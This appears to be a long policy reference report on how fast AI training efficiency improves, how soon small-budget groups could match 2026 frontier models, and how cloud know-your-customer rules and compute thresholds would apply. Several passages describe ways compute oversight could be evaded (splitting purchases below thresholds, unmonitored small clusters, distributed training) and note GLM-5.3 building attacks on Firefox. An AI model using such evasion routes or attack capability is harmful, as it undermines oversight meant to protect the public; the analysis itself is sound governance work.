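The most quoted figure for algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which compares hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predict text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give its result as a 2.83-fold gain each year and a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. (A 22,000-fold gain over eleven full years would be closer to 2.5-fold a year.) They also cite a later argument that some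 of the gain attributed to algorithms came from larger training runs, and that correcting for this might cut the total about tenfold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead, and got about sixfold a year. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, so models from different years have often taken different tests. To compare them, the team fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

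score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The equation puts all models on one scale, even if they took different tests. The drawback is that one number represents all of a model's abilities. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than the equation predicted and worse on one that uses images.

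Benchmark scores also reflect fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the 2024 study left out. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But those models need more compute for each answer, so part of that gain only shifts compute from training to inference.

### The 60-fold estimate

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that argues for strict limits on AI development, and fast catch-up supports its case. The paper estimates how quickly later developers match a capability that someone else has already reached. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is possible and can train on data from stronger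 models.

The analysis combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of the index, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The slope is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was nearly 60-fold.

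The estimated yearly gain varies widely across levels. It is 2-fold at one level and 30,000-fold at another, and the 2-fold figure is based on two models released about five weeks apart.

A critic objected that the result depended on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor methods. Later models can easily match such models with much less compute. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, did at least as well on most benchmarks and was trained with a twelfth of the compute. At that pace, training efficiency would improve almost 400-fold a year, a rate that reflects Llama's inefficient training more than progress in algorithms.

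When the author reran the analysis without the suspect models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result. The critic still thought the method overstated catch-up, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Both agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catch-up. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold.

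They ended up with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train, which would cost $8 million at the reference rate. The critic predicted that a year later some model would reach about the same score with 3×10^23 FLOP, or $630,000, a 13-fold gain, with a range of about $130,000 to $2.1 million. Current scores can't be used to check this forecast, because Artificial Analysis has evidently changed its scale since then. The much newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 55 in October, while the DeepSeek model had scored 66.

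| Estimate | Models | Measure of capability | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Hundreds, 2012–2023 | Text prediction | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | About 6-fold |
| MIRI, 2025 | Models from 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 16- to 60-fold |

For a group that wants to match an existing model on benchmarks, an algorithmic efficiency gain of between 6-fold and 16-fold a year looks most realistic. Threefold a year is a sensible guess for a group that can't train on the output of stronger models.

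### Catching up with a 2026 model

Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, about 210 times what $1 million buys. If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, the time to close a gap is:

years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly gain)

The table assumes that the budget and GPU prices stay the same and that the whole budget goes into one successful run.

| Budget | Gap to a run of 10^26 FLOP | Years at 3-fold | Years at 6-fold | Years at 16-fold |
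|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 21 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| $1 million | 210 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| $100,000 | 2,100 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| $10,000 | 21,000 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| $1,000 | 210,000 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 4.4 |

At 60-fold a year, the $1 million budget would need only 16 months.

If the cost of training a model of a given capability falls sixfold a year, a group with a tenth of the money has to wait only 1.3 years longer. A group that spends 90% of its $1 million on experiments has $100,000 left for the final training run, the same as a group that starts with $100,000 and a finished recipe, so it would wait 4.3 years instead of 3.

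Cheaper GPUs would shorten the wait. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a long-run trend in which computing speed per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If that continued, the wait with algorithms improving threefold a year would drop from 4.9 years to 3.9. But GPU prices rose in 2026.

These are times to match a fixed level of capability, but the best models keep improving. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If that continued for three years, a small group that had by then matched today's best model would be 42 points behind the new best models, about five times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

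Both sides use the new methods, so if laboratories kept their runs at the same size, the group would stay the same number of years behind. If the runs grew, it would fall further behind. Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run will use 1.5×10^27 FLOP. If better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold a year, a group with $1 million would take four and a half years to match that run.

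Frontier models may also have begun improving faster in 2026, after the period the estimates cover. OpenAI published the text-prediction error of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

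That figure combines larger runs with better methods, so it isn't an estimate of efficiency. It also leaves out everything after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on this measure, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. The sample is small, and at least one researcher suspects that the acceleration is a measurement artefact. But Anthropic also attributes much of its recent progress to algorithms. IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much.

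### Do the gains reach small buyers?

The catch-up table is based on the assumption that algorithmic improvements help a small group as much as they help a laboratory. Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements often did not.

The researchers began with small models and removed modern improvements one at a time. Most of the changes they tested saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the network design that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain found in the 2024 study.

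Gundlach and colleagues then compared LSTMs with Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale: it needed about an eighth of the compute to reach a fairly poor level of text prediction, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. They extrapolated this advantage to a typical notable model of 2023 and got 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training text, as in Chinchilla, multiplied the gain by another 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,400-fold. The Transformer and the better balance, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

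The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. The team didn't test changes to the training data or anything newer than 2023. Better settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than small ones, but their small-scale results apply to training runs of 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, which cost a few cents at most. They extrapolate to a 2023 level of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which costs about $27,000 at the reference rate, so a group with $100,000 is already well into the range where the Transformer helps.

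A bigger problem for the catch-up calculation is that past gains can't be repeated. A Claude model from 2026 is presumably already a Transformer with a sensible balance of model size and training text, so adopting those methods won't make it cheaper to match. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example. As training runs grow, the measured efficiency of mixture-of-experts models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A high historical rate can therefore come partly from an old invention becoming more valuable as runs grew.

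Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this bias is small in the figures AI companies probably use themselves. The essay is about whether AI could improve its own software at runaway speed without more chips, but the arithmetic is relevant here too. All the numbers are invented:

1. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026.
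2. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain looks like 3.3-fold.
3. If the company tries its 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, it gets a model that the 2025 methods would have matched with 2.5×10^25. The gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

With these numbers, the correction would lengthen the wait for a $1 million budget from 4.4 to 5.8 years. The bias is small because the company compares methods only a year apart, while the 2024 study covers a decade in which training runs grew enormously. Nobody outside the companies can check this, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

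A method that works best at large scale can help a small group reach older capabilities even as it widens a large laboratory's lead. Suppose it cuts the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Anyone with 10^25 FLOP can then have that capability. A laboratory that uses the same method with 10^26 FLOP benefits even more, so its lead grows.

People who train very small models have seen slower progress. Karpathy's nanochat matched GPT-2 in early 2026 for about a six-hundredth of what he estimates OpenAI paid in 2019. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough breakdown of that saving:

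| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |

The essay's author has never trained a language model and presents the split as a guess, but the FLOP counts support the general picture. From GPT-2 to nanochat, the compute needed fell 6- to 56-fold in seven years, or 1.3- to 1.8-fold a year. The range is wide because GPT-2's compute is uncertain. At threefold a year, the compute needed would have fallen 2,200-fold.

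The same essay estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. If small groups got only those improvements, it would take 20 years before $1 million could train a model as good as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. But much of the progress comes from better data, and some of the best data is public. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found a tenfold gain in efficiency from DCLM, an open dataset, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. That much compute costs $210 to $21,000, which is the scale at which individuals work. Most other web datasets in the study differed from one another in efficiency by no more than threefold.

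### Methods that laboratories keep secret

The leading companies publish less and less about how they train their models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could accelerate other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

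Even summary figures are sensitive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing its prediction errors showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, and Kaplan notes that labs rarely share such data. McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If that is true, some of Anthropic's advantage comes from methods that a small group can't look up.

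*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that companies also spend billions of dollars a year on training material written by human experts. This material improves a company's measured efficiency but doesn't help anyone outside the company.

Secrets spread as employees change jobs, other researchers rediscover the same ideas, and developers of open-weight models publish many of their methods. A small team can also benefit from secret data without seeing it, by training on a stronger model's answers. The best open-weight models lag the frontier by only about three months on standard benchmarks, which suggests that large competitors learn the secrets quickly. But the developers of these models spend hundreds of millions of dollars on compute, and a group with $1 million has to wait for them to publish a training recipe.

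### Could a small team invent the methods itself?

Barnett, who works at MIRI, studied how much compute researchers had needed to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models they build on. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

About half of the improvements would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, which together rent for $24 an hour at the reference rate. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, which costs about $5,000 at most, would also have allowed about half. The examples below show how much the requirements vary.

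| Improvement | What it does | Compute for the experiments | Cost at the reference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of modern language models | 4×10^19 FLOP | $84 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.4×10^20 FLOP | $290 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Calculates attention with less memory traffic | 6.2×10^20 FLOP | $1,300 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the parameters, their corrections and the optimiser's records among many GPUs | Negligible | Little compute, but hardware as fast as about 50 H100s |

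A quarter of the improvements, including ZeRO, needed almost no total compute. They give mathematically the same results as older methods, so researchers only had to run them briefly to show they were faster. Some of those tests still needed many GPUs at once.

So $1,000 would pay for the published experiments behind the Transformer more than ten times over. But those experiments are a small part of the work. Barnett leaves out failed attempts, earlier research that an invention built on, and later tests that showed it still worked in large models. For Olmo 3, development of all kinds took 82% of the compute. Barnett also counts every improvement equally, whether it saved 5% or changed the field. He doesn't cover closed laboratories' secret methods or reinforcement learning.

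A limitation in the opposite direction is that most of these researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to economise. With tighter limits, they could have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones earlier.

Among algorithmic improvements that needed a significant amount of compute to find, the total compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than hardware got cheaper. If the trend continued to 2028, the median improvement of this kind would take 10^24 FLOP, or $2.1 million, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. A small team could still find some improvements but would lack the compute for most.

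Scale-dependent methods make this harder. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important invention may look modest, or even harmful, in a small test. A team with eight H100s could invent an architecture as important as the Transformer, see a 10% gain and drop it. A laboratory that can test the idea at a hundred times the scale is more likely to recognize its importance.

### Who reaches a new capability first?

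*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone gets better performance for the same money. A large investor therefore reaches a new capability first. Further efficiency gains bring it within reach of developers with less money, but by then the large investor has something better.

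The next table applies this to three constant budgets, assuming efficiency rises sixfold a year. It shows how much compute someone still using 2026 methods would need to get the same results as each budget.

| Year | $1 million | $10 million | $210 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | 4.8×10^24 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 2.9×10^24 | 2.9×10^25 | 6×10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.7×10^25 | 1.7×10^26 | 3.6×10^27 |
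| 2029 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 2.2×10^28 |

The team with $10 million passes today's level during 2028, and the group with $1 million reaches it in 2029. The laboratory is still 210 times ahead of that group, and its lead will be larger if new methods help more at large scale.

### Does the lead protect anyone?

The case that it does is strongest in cybersecurity. A laboratory learns what a new model can do before anyone with a small budget can train an equivalent, so it can use the model to look for flaws in important software and give the developers time to fix them. With a three-year lead, defenders could have found most of the flaws that the small group's model can find. They would also have much better models for detecting an attack.

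The most dangerous abilities may also need more compute than the typical Claude model. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP and that improvements in 2026 made training three times as efficient. Training an equivalent model would then still take 10^26 FLOP and cost $210 million. Both assumptions are guesses, but they show that a large gain in efficiency can leave the strongest models far beyond a small budget for years.

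Some abilities, though, are dangerous however much better the leading models become. If a model can guide someone through making a deadly pathogen, that danger remains even when a laboratory has a better model. The better model might help to design a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. A lead of two or three years may be too short for that, and it protects other people only if the leading company shares its findings and someone uses the time to prepare, rather than just to develop new products.

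Software defences can be slow too. GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users, so users were still exposed to flaws the defenders already knew about.

backslashN raises a related worry about proposals for international agreements. One of them would let researchers publish their methods, on the reasoning that inspectors would watch every computing cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If frontier training needs less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters that nobody watches could become dangerous sooner.

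The sceptics have the better argument about harms that need a slow physical response, but the lead is more useful where defenders can act within months. The lead lasts two to five years only for capabilities that small groups have to train themselves. Once a company releases the weights of a comparable model, small groups can download it the same day, and the best open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by months.

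## Who checks who is buying compute, and what do the rules leave out?

American law has no general requirement that cloud companies verify who rents their GPUs. The laws with compute thresholds regulate the developers of AI models, not the sellers of compute. None of the five budgets in this reference buys enough compute to reach the thresholds meant for the most capable models, but the two largest buy enough to bring a developer under lighter duties in the European Union.

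### What sellers already know

A company that bills by the GPU-hour has to record who pays, which chips they use and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that sellers could use these records, along with basic technical data about their machines, to work out how much compute a job has used and whether it is training a large model or running one. They wouldn't need to read the customer's code or data.

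The compute estimate would be rough because it depends on utilisation. At an H100's full speed, 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million GPU-hours, which cost $8.4 million at the reference rate. At 40% utilisation, it takes 7 million GPU-hours and costs $21 million. A seller would conclude that a customer who had spent $10 million had passed 10^25 FLOP if it assumed full speed, but not if it assumed 40% utilisation.

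Sellers can't find out what data a model was trained on, or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, unless the customer gives them access. Some sellers offer "confidential computing", which makes it impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Heim and colleagues hope customers could one day use this technology to prove these details without revealing anything else.

The limits that AWS and Runpod set on new accounts are probably meant more to prevent fraud and unpaid bills than to find out what customers are doing. On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, the customer deals with the platform but the machine belongs to someone else, so different parties may hold the billing records and the technical data.

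### What a know-your-customer duty would add

Banks must check who their customers are, and several researchers want a similar know-your-customer (KYC) duty for compute. The most detailed early proposal is by Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A seller might have to:

- collect a company's proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and board members
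- record the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of key staff and of everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it
- ask what the compute is for, and who else will use it if the customer sublets
- watch for use that doesn't match the stated purpose
- report customers who fit a high-risk profile, for example because they are on a sanctions list or the source of their money is unclear.

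Most of this assumes the customer is a company, but individuals and groups of friends have no directors to list.

Egan and Heim deliberately exclude small customers from their proposal. They suggest setting the threshold at the compute used to train models like GPT-4, a level only a handful of developers had reached at the time. They put GPT-4's training cost at $50 million and reason that anyone who can pay that much can handle the paperwork. Even the $10 million budget buys about a quarter of GPT-4's compute. They acknowledge that some much smaller models have already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. But they argue that monitoring all models would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful, so they leave those models to other safeguards.

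Governments would regularly review the proposed threshold and might lower it as training became more efficient, or raise it if society got better at handling the risks.

Banking also shows how such rules can fail. American regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people split large sums into smaller ones, which is now a crime in itself. A published compute threshold would likewise tempt customers to split their purchases to stay below it.

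Besides record-keeping, Heim and colleagues want sellers to verify what large customers do and, in some cases, to cut off those who break the rules. They also recommend covering domestic customers who use frontier-scale compute, whereas the American government planned checks on foreigners.

### The American proposal and its successors

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers run customer identification programmes. According to the National Law Review, the proposal would also let the department restrict certain foreigners' access to American cloud services, and require sellers to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

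Only the reporting duty depended on the size of the model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, the proposal would have required sellers to keep track of all their customers' identities and verify those of foreign customers. A student abroad renting one gaming card from an American company would presumably have had to prove their identity, while an American spending $10 million would have had to do little more than establish that they were American. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected all customers to face more questions when opening an account, and foreigners to face the most significant ones.

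The Department of Commerce took comments on its proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers until 29 April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the proposal as not enacted. The proposal rested partly on a 2021 order about cyberattacks and partly on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

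Two later bills also suggest that the rule proposed in 2024 never took effect, because neither would add much if it were already in force. A January draft for Representative Josh Gottheimer would order the department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers (U.S. Congress, 2026). In June, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*).

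American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but don't clearly cover renting the same chips through the cloud, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. Senator McCormick's office (2025) quotes a stronger view, that the Bureau of Industry and Security has no authority to require a licence for such access. The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau that authority.

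The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), and it appears not to have become law by December. IAPS thinks the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

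Under the Act, a private buyer in America or Europe would probably notice only extra questions from the seller. Sellers would have more to do. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that they have built their compliance work on the assumption, held for nearly twenty years, that providing computing power is not an export.

The Commerce Department has moved faster on chip rules than on customer identity rules. It issued an interim rule in November to close an AI chip loophole (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

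### Where the compute thresholds fall

Regulators use compute to choose which models to examine, because it is hard to know in advance what a model will be able to do. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call training compute the most suitable measure currently available for identifying models to look at more closely, since it can be counted and tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks.

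The table assumes that a developer spends the whole budget on one training run.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Cost at the reference rate | Budgets large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | $210,000 | $1 million and $10 million |
| EU AI Act, model with systemic risk | 10^25 | $21 million | None |
| Anthropic's proposal for a federal law | 10^25, plus a revenue or spending test | $21 million | None |
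| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $210 million | None |

The lowest threshold is in the European Commission's guidelines, which as a rule of thumb treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. A $1 million training run would be well above this threshold.

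The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. The $10 million budget normally buys about half that much compute, but a very efficient team could just cross the threshold if it rented GPUs at $1.70 an hour and reached 50% utilisation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

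California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers to be open about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). CSIS notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have put duties on sellers of compute, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

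In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a federal law with a 10^25 threshold. The law would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework puts no duties on sellers of compute.

Anthropic earlier supported SB 53 and called its 10^26 threshold a starting point. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, now says 10^26 alone could miss capable models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

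David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the 10^25 threshold. In October he wrote that a bill circulating in Congress, which he attributed to Anthropic, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he said the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute leading models use, and argued that it would help the richest laboratories by raising costs for smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

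Sacks is right that the number of models above the threshold will grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 of them by the end of 2028. But his comparison fits only the largest models, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. And if the bill keeps the revenue and spending test from Anthropic's framework, it won't apply to a team with $10 million.

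Anthropic's chief executive has since outlined his own plan for federal legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. None of them is a requirement to check who is buying compute.

### What falls outside the rules

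Even if Egan and Heim's scheme became law, the rules wouldn't cover most of what small buyers do with compute. The scheme's checks apply to rented machines, so they wouldn't cover a gaming card at home. Egan and Heim leave open whether hardware sellers should have similar duties.

Customers who buy from several sellers are also hard to check, because each seller knows only about the hours it sold and may have no reason to look closely. Egan and Heim propose that sellers share information, and they ask the government for guidance because American competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other.

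Resale adds another company between the seller and the user. The 2024 proposal tried to address this by covering foreign resellers. Egan and Heim also propose that sellers ask about subletting, which some tenants did during the 2026 shortage.

Training over the internet splits one run across machines with many owners. At least 70 participants supplied machines for Covenant-72B, so a seller that rented to one of them would have seen only a fraction of the run. A threshold for developers works better than checks by sellers in this case, because it applies to the whole run's compute, wherever the machines are. Covenant-72B took 4.8×10^23 FLOP, enough to count as a general-purpose model under the EU guidelines. But it may be harder to decide who the developer is when anyone can join.

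Fine-tuning usually takes too little compute to reach any threshold. The EU guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B to make the s1 reasoning model cost $21, while a third of Qwen2.5-32B's training compute would be about 1.2×10^24 FLOP, or $2.5 million.

Inference is a larger gap, since it is what most small buyers pay for and the thresholds count only training compute. Egan and Heim leave open how to deal with large-scale inference. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each to build and required no further training.

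### Proposals that would reach small clusters

Some proposals would control the chips themselves, so that it matters less who rents them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would keep a worldwide register of chips, check who buys them, control how many chips factories make, and require hardware that blocks training runs above a limit. The founder of the campaign group PauseAI co-wrote the paper.

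Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster as examples of limits. A cluster at that limit would have about 100,000 H100s, which would cost $300,000 an hour to rent. The $10 million budget pays for a cluster one twenty-fifth of that size for about a month, so even this regime would affect small buyers mainly through the register and the checks on chip buyers. But the limits would come down as training methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise them, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of compute.

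Many of their mechanisms come from researchers at MIRI, whose own draft international agreement, published in November 2025, sets much lower limits. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how it was used.

| Budget, spent on one run over 90 days | Training FLOP | H100s | Treatment under MIRI's draft |
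|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5×10^20 | Less than one | Too small to count |
| $10,000 | 5×10^21 | 1.5 | Too small to count |
| $100,000 | 5×10^22 | 15 | Monitored run, on a cluster just under the chip limit |
| $1 million | 5×10^23 | 154 | Monitored run in a declared facility |
| $10 million | 5×10^24 | 1,543 | Banned |

A training run would require monitoring once it cost about $21,000 and would be illegal once it cost about $2.1 million. Repeating GPT-3's training would require monitoring, and repeating DeepSeek-V3's would be illegal.

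The 16-H100 threshold would have little effect on people with gaming cards at home, because matching that speed takes about 75 RTX 5090s, which would cost nearly $500,000 at November's price. The Tsinghua group that trained Puro-2B on up to 96 of these cards would have needed a declared facility. Most rented GPUs would be in declared facilities anyway, since data centres hold far more than 16 chips.

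MIRI's draft also restricts research into better training methods, because such methods would let smaller clusters do more. Plan A, another proposal for an international agreement to slow AI development, instead makes companies publish their advances and, as backslashN describes it, relies on inspectors to monitor every cluster large enough to use them.

### Does Anthropic's disclosure undermine these agreements?

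On 5 December 2026, the day after Anthropic revealed how little compute most of its 2026 models had needed, backslashN wrote on LessWrong that this looked like very bad news for agreements based on counting compute. backslashN added that unmonitored clusters might soon become dangerous, or might already be.

Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, drew the narrower conclusion that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so the pause couldn't last as long. One reason is that frontier training takes less compute than people thought. The other is that better training methods seem easier to find, and Plan A would hand all of them to the people running the secret projects.

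Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov estimates that matching Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and that matching Fable 5.2 would take more. A government might be able to hide the 32,500 H100s needed for a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP, but a small group couldn't pay for them.

Nesov's point matters for today's small buyers, but an agreement could rely on it for only a limited time. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would allow outside a declared facility, would perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year of training at 40% utilisation. That is one five-hundredth of 10^26. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, the cluster could match a 10^26 run of 2026 after about three and a half years. If they cut it threefold a year, it would take nearly six years.

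The disclosure shortens that time less than backslashN fears. If typical frontier models had taken as much compute as Grok 4, about 5×10^26 FLOP, the wait would have been about 11 months longer, assuming algorithms improve sixfold a year. That is a small change for an agreement meant to last a decade. The more serious possibility is that algorithms are now improving faster than the older estimates suggest. If they improve 16-fold a year, the cluster of 16 H100s would catch up in a little over two years.

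Judging by these figures, MIRI's approach has one advantage over Plan A's. By slowing research, it would also slow the rate at which small clusters become more capable, whereas Plan A's compulsory publication would speed it up. But policing research is much harder than counting chips, and eight H100s, half the draft's limit, would have been enough to make about half of the pretraining improvements that Barnett studied.

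Lower thresholds would help for a while. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 15 months and 10^24 in just over two and a half years. Any fixed threshold will therefore need revising, and each revision will bring more small developers under the rules. For this reason, Anthropic's framework suggests that regulators may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

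The laboratories are also discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which is a model's text-prediction error before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits based partly on this loss, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The obvious one for small groups is that a developer has to test its own model and report the result honestly, whereas an inspector can count chips without the developer's help.

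### Is it worth checking small customers?

Privacy is the strongest objection. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a seller could hold the home addresses and government identification numbers of a customer's owners and senior staff. That may be reasonable for a company spending $50 million, but it is harder to justify for a student spending $50. Any such database can also leak. Checking what people do with their machines would be even more intrusive. Egan and Heim expect an industry backlash if rules threaten confidential data, citing the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple as an example of such a conflict.

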